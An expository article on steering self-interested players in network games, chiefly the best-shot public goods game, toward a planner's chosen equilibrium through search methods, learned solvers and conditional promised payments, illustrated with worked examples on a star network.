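# Steering self-interested players on a network toward a chosen equilibrium

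## Games on networks and the planner's problem

A game on a network is a mathematical model of people whose choices matter mainly to those close to them. Each player is a node, and a link joins two players, called neighbours, who affect each other. A player's payoff, the number that measures how well she does, depends on her own action and her neighbours' actions. Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues (2006), in *Network Games*, gave a general framework for these games, whose uses include modelling how people provide public goods and collect information. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015), in *Games Played on Networks*, add peer effects and the adoption of new technology to these applications.

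Many of these games have several stable outcomes, some much better than others, and players left to themselves can settle in a poor one. The planner is an outside party who wants a particular outcome. She can pay players and add or remove links, but she cannot command anyone. An intervention is any change she makes to a player's payoffs or to the network. The practical questions are which interventions work, how much they cost and whether their effect lasts after she stops.

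### Best responses, complements and substitutes

A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others are doing. If every player is at a best response, nobody gains by changing her action alone, and the combination of actions is a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, or pure equilibrium for short. "Pure" means that each player chooses one action instead of randomising. Two players might still gain by changing their actions together, and an equilibrium need not be good for anybody.

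In a simple example, seven colleagues all work with one another, and each chooses between an old program and a new one. A player gets 1 for each colleague who uses the old program with her, 2 for each who uses the new one with her, and nothing for each who uses a different program from hers. If all seven use the old program, each gets 6, and anyone who switches alone drops to 0, so this is an equilibrium. Everyone using the new program is also an equilibrium, with 12 each. The actions are complements, meaning that a player has more incentive to take an action when a neighbour takes it. A game with this property is a coordination game.

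A player's best response in such a game depends on a threshold. Suppose she gets *a* when she and a neighbour both choose A, *d* when both choose B, *b* when she alone chooses A and *c* when she alone chooses B. Xia, McAvoy and Su (2025), in *Behavioral alignment in social networks*, show that A is her best response if the share of her neighbours choosing A exceeds (*d* − *b*)/(*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*). In the office example, A is the new program, *a* = 2, *d* = 1 and the other payoffs are zero. The threshold is therefore one third, so a player switches to the new program once more than two of her six colleagues have switched.

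Actions are substitutes when neighbours' actions lower a player's incentive to act. For example, two adjacent towns are each deciding whether to pay for a fire brigade, and one brigade can serve both. Each town would pay if the other did not, but would rather the other paid, so there are two pure equilibria, each with exactly one town paying. Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues (2019), in *On games with coordinating and anti-coordinating agents*, distinguish complements, where a player's best response rises with the actions of others, from substitutes, where it falls. This distinction is separate from whether neighbours' actions help or hurt the player. The second town benefits when the first pays, and is less inclined to pay itself as a result.

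### The best-shot game on a star

The fire brigade is a small case of the best-shot game, which runs through much of the work on this subject. Each player either invests in some good or does not, and a single investor among a player and her neighbours gives that player the full benefit. Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi (2021), in *Solving Graph-based Public Good Games with Tree Search and Imitation Learning*, write the payoffs as follows, with a cost *c* between 0 and 1:

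- a player who invests gets 1 − *c*;
- a player who does not invest but has an investing neighbour gets 1;
- a player who does not invest and has no investing neighbour gets 0.

So a player's best response is to invest when none of her neighbours does, and otherwise to hold back. In any pure equilibrium, no two investors share a link, since either could stop and save *c*. Every player who holds back has at least one investing neighbour, since otherwise she would gain 1 − *c* by investing. Graph theorists call a set of nodes a maximal independent set if no two of its members are linked and every node outside it is linked to at least one member. The pure equilibria of the best-shot game are therefore exactly the maximal independent sets of its network, a result Darvariu and colleagues credit to Bramoullé and Kranton.

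Every player has access to the good in equilibrium, so equilibria differ in welfare only in the total cost of investment. Social welfare, the sum of all players' payoffs, is the number of players minus the costs of those who invest. If all players have the same cost, welfare is higher when fewer invest. Bramoullé and Kranton (2007), in *Public goods in networks*, found that every network has an equilibrium in which some players contribute and others free ride, and that this specialisation can benefit society when the contributors together have links to many others.

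The simplest example is a star, which Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour (2010) use for the same purpose in *Optimal equilibria of the best shot game*. One player, the hub, is linked to five others, the leaves, who are not linked to each other. Let *c* = 0.5.

| Who invests | Hub's payoff | Each leaf's payoff | Social welfare | Pure equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the hub | 0.5 | 1 | 5.5 | Yes |
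| Only the leaves | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | No: each would rather stop |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | No: each would rather invest |

There are no other equilibria. If the hub invests, every leaf does best to hold back. If the hub holds back, no leaf has a neighbor who invests, so every leaf does best to invest.

When only the five leaves invest, no player gains by switching. If a leaf stops investing, her payoff falls from 0.5 to 0, because her only neighbour is the hub, who does not invest. If the hub starts investing, her payoff falls from 1 to 0.5. The group therefore keeps providing five units when one would be enough. Moving to the better equilibrium would give each leaf an extra 0.5 and take 0.5 from the hub, a net gain of 2. Talking it over might not bring about the move, because the hub would lose by it. Hirvonen, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Classifying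 Convergence Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games*, describe the best-shot game as a problem of coordination as well as free riding. The star has both problems, because someone has to provide the good, and the hub, who could supply everyone with one unit, does better when the leaves invest instead.

Larger networks have many more equilibria where players can get stuck. Dall'Asta and colleagues generated a random network of 20 players with four links each and counted 128 pure equilibria, each with four to eight investors.

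### Where players end up when they revise one at a time

To predict what an intervention will do, a planner needs a model of how players react to change, usually best-response dynamics. Players revise one at a time, each switching to a best response to her neighbours' current actions. In the version in *Network games with heterogeneous players* (Cao, Sánchez and Zhang, 2026), a player who finds two actions equally good keeps the one she has. Players in this model are short-sighted and do not consider what their neighbours will do next, or whether holding out might push someone else into contributing. The process stops only at a pure equilibrium, because anywhere else some player would switch at her next turn.

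The activation order, the order in which players revise, can decide which equilibrium that is. Suppose nobody in the star invests at first. If the hub moves first, she invests and the leaves never do. If a leaf moves first, she invests, so the hub holds back and the other four leaves invest for themselves. When all six players are equally likely to move first, the good equilibrium is reached one time in six. Reaching an equilibrium here also depends on players revising one at a time. If all six revised at once, they would all invest, then all stop because each had an investing neighbour, then all invest again, and so on forever.

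When players take turns, the best-shot game always settles quickly. Hirvonen and colleagues define a round as a stretch in which every player revises exactly once, in any order, and prove that two rounds are enough from any starting point. After the first round, no two investors are neighbours, because whichever revised later would have seen the other investing and held back. In the second round, no investor has a reason to stop, and any player who still lacks an investing neighbour starts to invest. The investors then form a maximal independent set. The minority game, in which each player tries to differ from most of her neighbours, can take longer. They also show that the number of rounds it needs can grow at least logarithmically with the number of players.

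A more general way to prove that players settle is to find a potential, a single number computed from everyone's actions that goes up whenever one player switches to something better for herself. There are only finitely many combinations of actions, so the number cannot go up for ever. The switching has to end, and it can end only at a pure equilibrium. A game that has such a number is a potential game. Vanelli and colleagues write one down for coordination among players who all have links to one another. If player *i*'s action *x*ᵢ is either +1 or −1, and *d*ᵢ measures how far she leans towards −1, the potential is

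Φ(*x*) = ½ Σ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ − Σ *d*ᵢ*x*ᵢ,

where the first sum runs over all ordered pairs of different players. That first term counts the pairs who agree and subtracts the pairs who disagree. When a player switches, Φ changes by exactly as much as her own payoff. For a population in which everyone prefers to differ, −Φ does the same job.

The best-shot game is also a potential game; Darvariu and colleagues credit the proof to Levit and co-workers in 2018. One potential for it is half the number of investors minus the number of links that join two investors. This potential rises by a half when a player with no investing neighbour starts to invest, and by at least a half when a player with one or more investing neighbours stops. Because every self-interested move raises the potential, players eventually stop at an equilibrium, but it may not be the one with the highest welfare. On the star, the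 potential is 0.5 when only the hub invests and 2.5 when only the leaves do, yet welfare is lower when the leaves invest.

Ramazi, Riehl and Cao (2016), in *Networks of conforming or nonconforming individuals tend to reach satisfactory decisions*, proved the broadest result of this type for choices between two actions. Their players follow thresholds, so a coordinating player takes an action if enough of her neighbours do, and an anti-coordinating player takes it if few enough do. If all the players are coordinating, or all are anti-coordinating, the network reaches an equilibrium with probability one. This holds for any network and any mix of thresholds, even if some players revise at the same time. The theorem covers the best-shot game, where a player invests if no neighbour does, because this is an anti-coordinating rule with a very low threshold.

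The theorem does not cover populations that mix the two types, where the guarantee can fail even with only two players. Vanelli and colleagues give the example of matching pennies, in which one player wants to match the other's choice and the second wants to differ. Whatever they choose, one of them would rather switch, so there is no pure equilibrium.

*Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations* (Sakhaei, Maleki and Ramazi, 2022) gives an example of a three-player population that never settles, although all three follow the same rule. Each player is red or blue, and on her turn takes whichever colour is less common in the group. With two reds and one blue, a red player who gets a turn goes blue. That leaves two blues and one red, so a blue player who gets a turn goes red. No colouring satisfies all three. These players count their own colour along with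 the others', whereas a best response takes the others' actions as given and leaves out one's own. The example is therefore not a counterexample to the 2016 theorem, even though every player is trying to be different. If the players used best responses, two reds and one blue would be an equilibrium, because each red sees one red and one blue and has no reason to switch, while the blue sees two reds and stays blue.

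Cao and colleagues allow every player her own payoffs and show how to rewrite any such two-action game with three types: conformists, who follow the majority of their neighbours; rebels, who go against it; and stubborn players, who never change. A pure equilibrium exists if no link joins a conformist to a rebel. One also exists if, for one of the two actions, at least half of every conformist's neighbours are either conformists or stubborn players fixed on that action. But they prove that large, sparse random networks that mix the types almost surely have no pure equilibrium. A planner facing such a population may therefore have no pure equilibrium to steer towards. For this reason, most of the work on steering studies populations of one type, where play reliably settles.

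### The problem that Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi left open

Darvariu and colleagues (2021) considered a planner who knows the whole network of a best-shot game and wants the equilibrium with the highest welfare, or the fairest one. They introduced a tree search that builds good equilibria one investor at a time. This addressed which outcomes self-interested players could sustain, but they wrote in their closing discussion that moving players to such an outcome remained "a challenging problem". They named two kinds of intervention to explore, incentives for individual players and changes to the network. They suggested that best-response dynamics could predict the effect of each, so that finding a good set of interventions becomes a search problem.

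The gap is slightly narrower than this suggests, because Dall'Asta and colleagues had already proved that a planner can move the best-shot game from any pure equilibrium to any other. She induces a player who is not investing to invest, waits for the others to finish responding, and repeats. Each round ends in a new equilibrium, and she reaches her chosen one in a finite number of rounds. The proof does not consider the cost of each step or how to choose a low-cost route, and it does not cover link edits or other games. The planner in their paper does not know the best equilibrium or even the network, and their trial-and-error procedure for finding that equilibrium is guaranteed to succeed only given unlimited time. Darvariu and colleagues used this procedure as a competing algorithm for computing equilibria.

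"Moving players to a better outcome" can also mean three different tasks, and a method for one may be useless for another. One is to make the target an equilibrium. The best outcome on the star happens to be an equilibrium, but this is not true of every network. Suppose two such stars are joined by a link between their hubs, making twelve players. Everyone is served with the fewest investors when both hubs invest, which gives a welfare of 11. This is not an equilibrium, because each hub would rather stop investing while the other continues. In the best equilibrium, one hub and the other hub's five leaves invest, for a welfare of 9. If the link between the hubs is removed, the outcome with a welfare of 11 becomes an equilibrium. Bramoullé and Kranton made the general point in 2007 that a new link widens access to the good but weakens the incentive to provide it, so welfare can be higher in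 a network with missing links.

In other cases the target is already an equilibrium, but the players are in a different one and the planner must move them. On the single star, when only the leaves invest, the hub would lose 0.5 by investing too. A payment of slightly more than 0.5 makes investing the hub's best response, and the leaves then stop investing one by one as their turns come. Welfare falls from 3.5 to 3 when the hub starts investing, then rises to 5.5 as the leaves stop.

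Finally, the planner needs the new outcome to last after she stops paying the hub. Once all five leaves have stopped investing, the hub has no investing neighbour, so investing is her best response even without payment, and the planner can withdraw. If the planner withdraws when four leaves have stopped but the fifth has not yet had a turn, and the hub revises next, the hub sees one neighbour still investing and stops. The four leaves who had relied on her must then invest again, which returns the star to its original state after the planner has spent her money. The timing of the withdrawal therefore matters as much as the size of the payment. On the joined stars, no timing would help, because a planner who wanted both hubs to invest and left the link between them in place would have to pay each hub at least 0.5 for as long as she wanted the arrangement to last.

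## Finding an equilibrium worth aiming for

In the best-shot game, the equilibria a planner can choose as a target are the maximal independent sets of the network. Bramoullé and Kranton proved this link in 2007 for a richer game in which players choose how much to contribute. Their theorem, as *Mapping Game Theory to Quantum Systems* (2025) restates it, concerns "specialised" outcomes, where each player contributes either the full amount or nothing. Best-shot players have only those two options, so the theorem covers every pure equilibrium of their game.

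### Too many equilibria to list

The simplest way to find the best equilibrium is to list them all and compare, but this can take too long on a large network. Bramoullé and Kranton note in their later survey chapter that any connected network has several equilibria, and that the number can grow exponentially with the number of players. In a network of separate triangles, for example, exactly one player in each triangle invests in equilibrium, and it can be any of the three, so *n* players have 3^(*n*/3) equilibria. That is 243 for 15 players and about 5.6 × 10¹⁵ for 99 players. At a million a second, a computer would need 176 years to list the equilibria for 99 players. Darvariu and colleagues give 3^(*n*/3) as the order of the worst-case running time for the best listing algorithms.

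The first equilibrium found can be considerably worse than the best one. Dall'Asta and colleagues generated a 20-player network with a few well-connected hubs and counted 48 equilibria, each with between 4 and 12 investors. If investing costs 0.5, total welfare ranges from 14 in the worst equilibrium to 18 in the best.

### The planner's choice as an integer programme

Welfare in equilibrium is the number of players, *n*, minus the investors' costs. If *k* players invest, each at cost *c*, welfare is *n* − *ck*, so the best equilibrium is the smallest maximal independent set.

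When costs are unequal, the smallest set of investors may not be the best. Suppose investing costs the hub of the six-player star 0.9 and each leaf 0.1. Welfare is 5.1 when only the hub invests and 5.5 when only the five leaves do.

Both versions fit a standard form, the integer programme, in which software minimises a sum subject to linear constraints on whole-number variables. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if player *i* invests and 0 if she does not, and let *N*(*i*) be her neighbours. The planner's problem is:

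- minimise Σ *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ,
- subject to *x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ ≤ 1 for every link between two players *i* and *j*,
- and *x*ᵢ + Σ *x*ⱼ ≥ 1 for every player *i*, where the sum runs over *j* in *N*(*i*).

The first constraint stops two neighbours from both investing, and the second requires every player to invest or have a neighbour who does. Without the second, the cheapest answer would be for nobody to invest. If only the first were dropped, the answer for the two joined stars would be for both hubs to invest, which is cheap but not an equilibrium. *The Weighted Independent Domination Problem*, by Pinacho Davidson, Blum and Lozano, uses these constraints in a slightly larger problem that also puts weights on links. Setting those weights to zero gives the planner's problem.

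The problem is NP-hard even with equal costs, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance in time polynomial in *n*. *A Branch-and-Reduce Algorithm for Finding a Minimum Independent Dominating Set* (Gaspers and Liedloff, 2010) gives an exact algorithm that finds the smallest set with a time bound on the order of 1.3569ⁿ, compared with 1.4423ⁿ for listing. *Fast algorithms for min independent dominating set* (Bourgeois, 2009) gives a smaller bound of 2^(0.424*n*), or about 1.342ⁿ. Accepting an approximate answer helps surprisingly little. The same paper gives a method whose answer is at most *r* times the minimum, but for *r* = 4 its time bound is 2^(0.5*n*), which is worse than the bound for finding the minimum itself.

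These are worst cases, and ordinary instances can be much easier. Kapunac (2024), in *Integer Linear Programming Models and Greedy Heuristic*, ran a commercial solver on networks with weights on both nodes and links. The solver found the optimum for every 100-node network. Where node weights dominated, which is close to the planner's problem with unequal costs, the better of two formulations took about half a second or less on average. On 500-node random networks the solver ran out of time, with gaps of 14 to 31% between the best set it found and the bound it proved. But it took only 0.6 to 12.4 seconds on average for 500-node networks that joined nearby points on a plane, which are more like the network a planner would have when dealing with neighbouring towns.

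### Building an equilibrium one investor at a time

In 2021, Darvariu and colleagues instead used a program that starts with an empty set and adds one investor at a time. At each step it can add any player who is neither in the set nor a neighbour of someone in it. When no such player remains, the set is a maximal independent set, so every complete run ends at an equilibrium. The program receives a reward only at the end of a run, equal to the value of the planner's chosen objective. On the star, choosing the hub first ends the run at once. Choosing a leaf first rules out the hub, so the program must then add the other four leaves.

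This is a Markov decision process, a model of a sequence of choices in which the options and outcomes at each step depend only on the current state. To decide which player to add, the program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of a move by playing out many possible continuations:

1. From the current set, it follows moves it has already tried, each time taking the one with the highest score.
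2. When it reaches an untried move, it makes that move and then completes the set with random choices.
3. It calculates the reward of the finished equilibrium and credits it to each tried move along the way.

After 20*n* simulations, or 2,000 for a 100-player game, the program adds the player it has tried most often and starts again from the enlarged set. The score comes from a rule known as UCT. For adding player *a* to set *s* it is

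*R*(*s*,*a*)/*C*(*s*,*a*) + 2*c*ₚ √(2 ln *C*(*s*) / *C*(*s*,*a*)),

where *R*(*s*,*a*) is the total reward from simulations that made this move, *C*(*s*,*a*) is the number of those simulations, and *C*(*s*) is the number that passed through *s*. The first term is the average reward so far. The second is large for moves with few trials, so the search keeps returning to neglected options, and the constant *c*ₚ sets how often. On the star with equal costs of 0.5, every simulation that begins with the hub earns an average welfare of 0.917 per player and every one that begins with a leaf earns 0.583, so the search soon concentrates on the hub.

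Tree search has to start over on each new network, which is slow, so Darvariu and colleagues trained a graph neural network to imitate it. This kind of model computes a list of numbers for each node by repeatedly combining the node's features with those of its neighbours. Theirs also computes a list for an ideal next move, and assigns each available player a probability based on the distance between that player's list and the ideal one. Training brings these probabilities close to the share of simulations that the search gave each player. The trained model then picks the player with the highest probability at each step, without running any simulations.

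### The results of 2021

The experiments used games of 15, 25, 50, 75 and 100 players on three kinds of random network. Erdős–Rényi networks had 20% of all possible links, placed at random. In Barabási–Albert networks, each new player linked to two existing ones, favouring the well connected, which produces hubs. Watts–Strogatz networks were rings with about a tenth of the links rewired. Costs were either 0.5 for everyone or random between 0 and 1. Each combination of size and network type had 1,000 games for training, 100 for tuning and 100 for testing, and the researchers repeated the evaluation with ten random seeds.

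The comparison methods included best-response dynamics from a random start, the annealing procedure of Dall'Asta and colleagues, and a scheme by Levit and colleagues in which players pay their neighbours to switch. Two simple rules added one player at each step. One chose the best-connected available player, and the other chose the one with the lowest cost. The table gives average welfare per player across all five sizes.

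| Method | Erdős–Rényi, unequal costs | Barabási–Albert, unequal | Watts–Strogatz, unequal | Erdős–Rényi, equal costs | Barabási–Albert, equal | Watts–Strogatz, equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 0.867 | 0.691 | 0.782 | 0.866 | 0.691 | 0.779 |
| Best-connected first | 0.890 | 0.779 | 0.785 | 0.889 | 0.779 | 0.782 |
| Cheapest first | 0.912 | 0.727 | 0.846 | – | – | – |
| Side payments | 0.903 | 0.760 | 0.800 | 0.889 | 0.757 | 0.791 |
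| Annealing | 0.903 | 0.795 | 0.817 | 0.903 | 0.794 | 0.813 |
| Tree search | 0.940 | 0.815 | 0.876 | 0.910 | 0.795 | 0.824 |
| Imitation | 0.935 | 0.813 | 0.876 | 0.908 | 0.795 | 0.828 |

When all players have the same investment cost, welfare can be converted directly into the number of investors. In the 100-player Erdős–Rényi games, about 14 players invested under best response, 10 under annealing and 9 under tree search. In the 100-player Barabási–Albert games, the figures were about 64, 43 and 43. Almost all of the reduction came from using either search method instead of best response, and tree search improved on annealing by less than one investor.

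Tree search had a clearer lead when costs were unequal, but annealing was a weak comparison there because it is designed to reduce the number of investors and ignores their costs. On two of the three network types, annealing did worse than choosing the cheapest available player. Darvariu and colleagues did not test an equally simple rule, described by Pinacho Davidson and colleagues, that picks the player with the most remaining neighbours per unit of cost.

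They also had no exact answers for more than 15 players, though an integer programme could probably have found them. At 15 players, tree search came close to the optimum. Kapunac's 100-node random networks had between 5% and 25% of all possible links, a range that includes the 20% used in 2021.

The network trained to imitate the search reached about 99.5% or more of the search's average score and was roughly a thousand times faster on the largest games. On Watts–Strogatz networks with equal costs, it did better than the search, with average welfare of 0.828 against 0.821 at 100 players.

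### When the planner wants fairness

Darvariu and colleagues also searched for the fairest equilibrium. They measured fairness as one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same payoff. In full,

*F* = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ| / (2*n* Σⱼ *u*ⱼ),

where *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff. On the star with costs of 0.5, fairness is 0.924 when the hub invests and 0.881 when the leaves do.

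Tree search again outperformed the earlier methods in most settings. The exception was Barabási–Albert networks with equal costs and 50 or more players, where annealing scored highest. With 100 players, annealing scored 0.844, the imitating network 0.842, and tree search 0.840.

The formula suggests why. With equal costs only two payoffs occur, and if a share *s* of the players invest, fairness reduces to 1 − *cs*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *cs*). For *c* = 0.5, this is lowest when about 59% of players invest and rises on either side, since payoffs are also nearly equal when almost everyone invests. A random equilibrium on a 100-player Barabási–Albert network has about 63 investors. Adding a few more makes the outcome slightly fairer, so the random completions in the tree search may well have steered it the wrong way, toward more investors. Annealing avoided this problem because its moves were all aimed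 at reducing the number of investors.

Tree search could have avoided it too. When maximizing welfare, it found equilibria with about 43 investors on these same networks, which implies an average fairness of at least 0.844. These equilibria are fairer on average than the ones it found when maximizing fairness.

Because fairness falls and then rises as the number of investors grows, the fairest equilibrium under equal costs is always either the one with the fewest investors or the one with the most. A planner can find both and compare them.

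### Learned solvers against classical ones

Since 2021, researchers have compared learned and classical methods mostly on the maximum independent set problem. In the best-shot game with equal costs, the largest independent set is the equilibrium with the most investors, and so the worst for welfare. A good solver for this problem would not find the planner's welfare target, though it would settle half of the fairness comparison. The evidence about learned solvers is therefore indirect, but it is still relevant because finding the welfare target is a similar task.

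*Unrealized Expectations* (Wu, Zhao and Arora, 2025) tested recent learned solvers against KaMIS, a classical program that combines greedy choices, local search and rules for shrinking the network. KaMIS ran on a single processor thread, while the learned solvers ran on high-end graphics chips. On random networks of 1,000 nodes with 100 links each, KaMIS found sets averaging 66.6 nodes, and the best learned solver averaged 63.9. A greedy rule that always takes the node with the fewest remaining links averaged 60.6, and one diffusion model, a kind of model best known for generating images, averaged 55.4. On networks of 100 nodes with ten links each, the size of the largest games in the 2021 paper, KaMIS averaged 30.5 and the best learned solver 30.4.

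One of the learned solvers, like the imitating network of 2021, adds one node at a time and never removes one. Wu and colleagues reconstructed the order of the solver's choices and found that it behaved much like the greedy rule. The 2021 network does not seem to have had this problem. For small sets, the matching greedy rule adds the best-connected player first, and the 2021 network beat that rule on all three network types, by 0.828 to 0.782 on Watts–Strogatz networks with equal costs.

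*FrontierCO* (2025), a benchmark of large, realistic optimisation problems, similarly found that neural and language-model solvers trailed the best human-designed algorithms, although neural solvers did well on structured problems. *On the Slow Convergence to Trivial Solutions of Algorithms* (2026) helps explain why greedy rules are so hard to beat. Theory predicts a limit on what such local methods can find as the average number of links grows without bound. The paper shows that on large networks with realistic numbers of links, these methods do considerably better than that limit and approach it very slowly as the number of links grows.

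The gap has since narrowed. *Compute Time Scaling with Recursive Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) reports results on random networks of 700 to 800 nodes, where KaMIS averages 44.87. Most learned solvers fall short of this, but the paper's own small model, which runs repeatedly on each problem, exceeds it when generating 200 solutions in parallel. Three sampling methods that involve no learning do slightly better than that model, averaging 45.05 to 45.24, and the fastest takes under a second per network.

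Classical solvers can also fail to find the largest set. In *SailSearch*, Verma, Sarpatwar and colleagues (2026) worked with two AI agents to design networks that hide a known largest set. They ran thirteen solver configurations on nine such networks, with 960 to 3,996 nodes, for eight hours per run. All 154 runs missed the optimum. The best run on the largest network missed it by 15 nodes out of 999. A program written to recognise the hidden structure solved each network in under 0.08 seconds.

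Classical heuristics also exist for finding the smallest maximal independent set, which is what a planner wants when costs are equal. *An Efficient Local Search for the Minimum Independent Dominating Set Problem* (2018) presents one. The 2021 experiments did not include it, so they don't show whether tree search or imitation improves on specialised classical methods. For games of about 100 players, an integer programme is the sensible first choice, because it can also prove that its answer is optimal. Learned policies are easier to justify when a planner must solve many similar games quickly, or when her objective is hard to write as a linear sum, such as fairness when costs are unequal.

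### Where the approach stops working

All these methods need the whole network as input. If the data omit a link, the chosen set can include two neighbours, and one of them will then stop investing. A player can also be left with no investing neighbour if the data include a link that doesn't exist. The planner also needs to know the costs if they differ.

The approach of Darvariu and colleagues works only for games whose equilibria are maximal independent sets, and a slightly modified best-shot game may not be one of them. If one player's cost is above 1, she will not invest even when none of her neighbours does, so an equilibrium can leave her without the good. Equilibria also need not be maximal independent sets if a player requires two investing neighbours to get the full benefit.

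Neighbouring towns may not benefit equally from each other's flood defences, and a town upstream may not benefit at all from those downstream. For networks where benefits flow one way, *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks* (2025) replaces maximal independent sets with kernels. A kernel is a set of players with no links between them, such that every player outside the set benefits from at least one player in it. Some directed networks have no kernel. For example, suppose three players stand in a ring and each benefits only from the next one's investment. Each wants to invest exactly when the next does not, so investors and non-investors would have to alternate around the ring. This is impossible with three players, so the game has no pure equilibrium for a planner to aim at.

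## Promised payments and what they cost

The planner's most direct way to move players to a target equilibrium is to pay them. The cost depends on what the payments can be tied to. Reaching an equilibrium can cost her nothing if she can promise a player money that she owes only when other players act in certain ways, but she usually has to spend something if each player's reward can depend only on that player's own action.

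### Promises that never fall due

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004), in *K-Implementation*, study a planner who can influence a game only by promising payments. She announces in advance how much she will pay each player for every possible combination of actions. No payment can be negative, so she cannot fine anyone. She also cannot change the rules of the game or forbid an action.

The planner assumes only that no player takes a dominated action. An action is dominated if another action gives the player at least as much whatever the others do, and more in at least one case. If the planner's promised payments leave the target as the only undominated outcome, and she owes at most *k* in total when players reach it, the scheme is a *k*-implementation of the target.

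In their opening example, two users each choose between a fast server and a slow one. A user alone on the fast server gets 6, and a user alone on the slow one gets 4. If they share a server, each gets half as much, which is 3 on the fast server or 2 on the slow one. To get them to choose different servers, the planner promises the first user 10 if both choose the fast server, and the second user 10 if both choose the slow one.

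The fast server is now dominant for the first user. She gets 13 there instead of 4 if the second user also chooses it, and 6 instead of 2 if the second user doesn't. The slow server is dominant for the second user, who gets 4 there instead of 3 if the first user chooses the fast server, and 12 instead of 6 if she doesn't. They therefore choose different servers, so neither condition for payment is met and the planner pays nothing.

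### The price of a target

Let *z* be the target, with *z*ᵢ the action it assigns to player *i* and *z*₋ᵢ the actions it assigns to everyone else. Let *u*ᵢ be player *i*'s payoff before any promises. The planner wants *z*ᵢ to be dominant for every player, and Monderer and Tennenholtz find the cheapest way to do this as follows:

- A promise for any action other than *z*ᵢ only makes that action more tempting, so the planner should pay player *i* for *z*ᵢ alone.
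- For cases where someone else departs from *z*, she can promise player *i* as much as it takes to make *z*ᵢ the best choice. She owes none of this money if everyone ends up at *z*.
- For the case where all the others play *z*₋ᵢ, the promise has to match the most that player *i* could gain by deviating. The planner really does pay this amount.

Adding up the last item over all players gives the price of the target:

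*k*(*z*) = Σᵢ max [*u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *z*₋ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ, *z*₋ᵢ)],

where each maximum runs over all of player *i*'s actions *x*ᵢ. No term can be negative, because player *i* can always choose *z*ᵢ itself and gain zero. The price is therefore zero exactly when nobody can gain by deviating alone, so the outcomes that cost nothing are exactly the pure equilibria.

The formula does not include welfare. On the six-player star with an investment cost of 0.5, the good and bad equilibria both have a price of zero. Getting everyone to invest would cost 3, because each of the six players would gain 0.5 by stopping. On the two joined stars, the outcome in which both hubs invest has a price of 1, which the planner would have to pay every time the players play.

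### Conditional promises on the star

Suppose that only the five leaves invest, and the planner wants only the hub to do so. She promises the hub 0.5 for investing if at least one leaf invests. She promises each leaf 0.5 for not investing if the hub does not invest. The payoffs, including the promises, are then:

| Player | What the others do | Payoff from the target action | Payoff from the other action |
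|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | At least one leaf invests | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 1 |
| Hub | No leaf invests | 0.5 | 0 |
| Leaf | The hub invests | 1 | 0.5 |
| Leaf | The hub does not invest | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |

The target action is never worse than the alternative and is better in one case for each player, so it is dominant for everyone. At the target, the hub invests and no leaf does, so neither condition for payment holds and the planner owes nothing. She would owe 0.5 if the hub and at least one leaf invested. If the hub did not invest, she would owe 0.5 for each leaf that also did not, up to a maximum of 2.5 if nobody invested.

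The two ties in the table matter because they occur at the players' starting position, where only the leaves invest. There, the hub gets 1 whether or not she switches, and each leaf gets 0.5 either way, so players who switch only when it makes them better off would stay where they are. Raising each promise to 0.51 breaks the ties in favour of the target. The promises still cost nothing once players reach the target, but the largest possible debt rises to 2.55.

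But the planner may have to pay during the move. If players revise one at a time and she pays after every turn, she owes the hub 0.51 a turn from when it invests until the last leaf stops investing. If the leaves get their turns first, all five may stop before the hub starts, and the planner then owes 2.55 while nobody has the good.

She can avoid that risk by promising a payment only to the hub. Investing is then dominant for the hub, and once the hub invests, each leaf prefers to stop without any promise. The most she could owe falls to 0.51. The leaves' target action is no longer dominant, so this version works only if they respond to what the hub does, as best-response dynamics already assumes.

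With this condition, the planner also doesn't have to decide when to withdraw, because a promise that applies only while at least one leaf invests lapses on its own at the right moment.

### What the planner needs

Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that the planner can observe everyone's actions. She can easily see whether a town has a fire brigade, but it is harder to tell how much effort people put into collecting information their neighbours can use. If she cannot see whether a leaf has invested, she does not know whether she owes the hub anything.

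They also assume that players believe she will pay. On the star, players must believe that she would pay the leaves 2.5 in total if nobody invested, even though she would get nothing in return. A planner may therefore need a large reserve or a strong reputation to carry out a scheme on which she expects to spend nothing.

Under this scheme, a player with a dominant action doesn't need to know or predict what the others are doing, as she would under best-response dynamics. But dominance only removes the incentive to deviate alone. In the server example, the two users get 10 in total at the target but 16 if both choose the fast server, because that triggers the promise of 10. The first user could therefore pay the second to join her there. On the star, a promise of 0.51 lets the hub and one leaf gain 0.01 in total if the leaf invests unnecessarily, while a promise of 0.5 gives them no joint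 gain. If players can make side deals, the planner should keep her promises as small as she can.

### When any of several outcomes will do

A planner may accept any outcome in some set, such as the outcomes in which a particular town has a fire brigade. Her promises succeed if every combination of undominated actions lies in the set. The price formula is no longer enough, because she must also choose which acceptable action should dominate each unacceptable one, and her choice for one player can affect what she owes another.

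Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022), in *Game Implementation*, note that Monderer and Tennenholtz's proof that finding a cheap scheme for a set is NP-hard was wrong, and supply new proofs. They show that the problem is NP-hard even with two players and a budget of zero. It is also NP-hard on networks in which each player has two actions and at most three neighbours.

The network proof starts from a puzzle called exact cover. Given a list of items and a list of three-item groups, the task is to choose groups so that each item appears in exactly one chosen group. Chen and colleagues create a player for every item and every group, and link each item to the groups that contain it. The planner wants all the item players to choose "yes". An item player gets 1 for choosing "no", unless exactly one of her neighbours chooses "yes", in which case she gets nothing either way. The group players are indifferent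 between their choices, so tiny payments are enough to direct them. The planner avoids paying the item players only if the groups that choose "yes" form an exact cover, so finding a cheap scheme means solving the puzzle.

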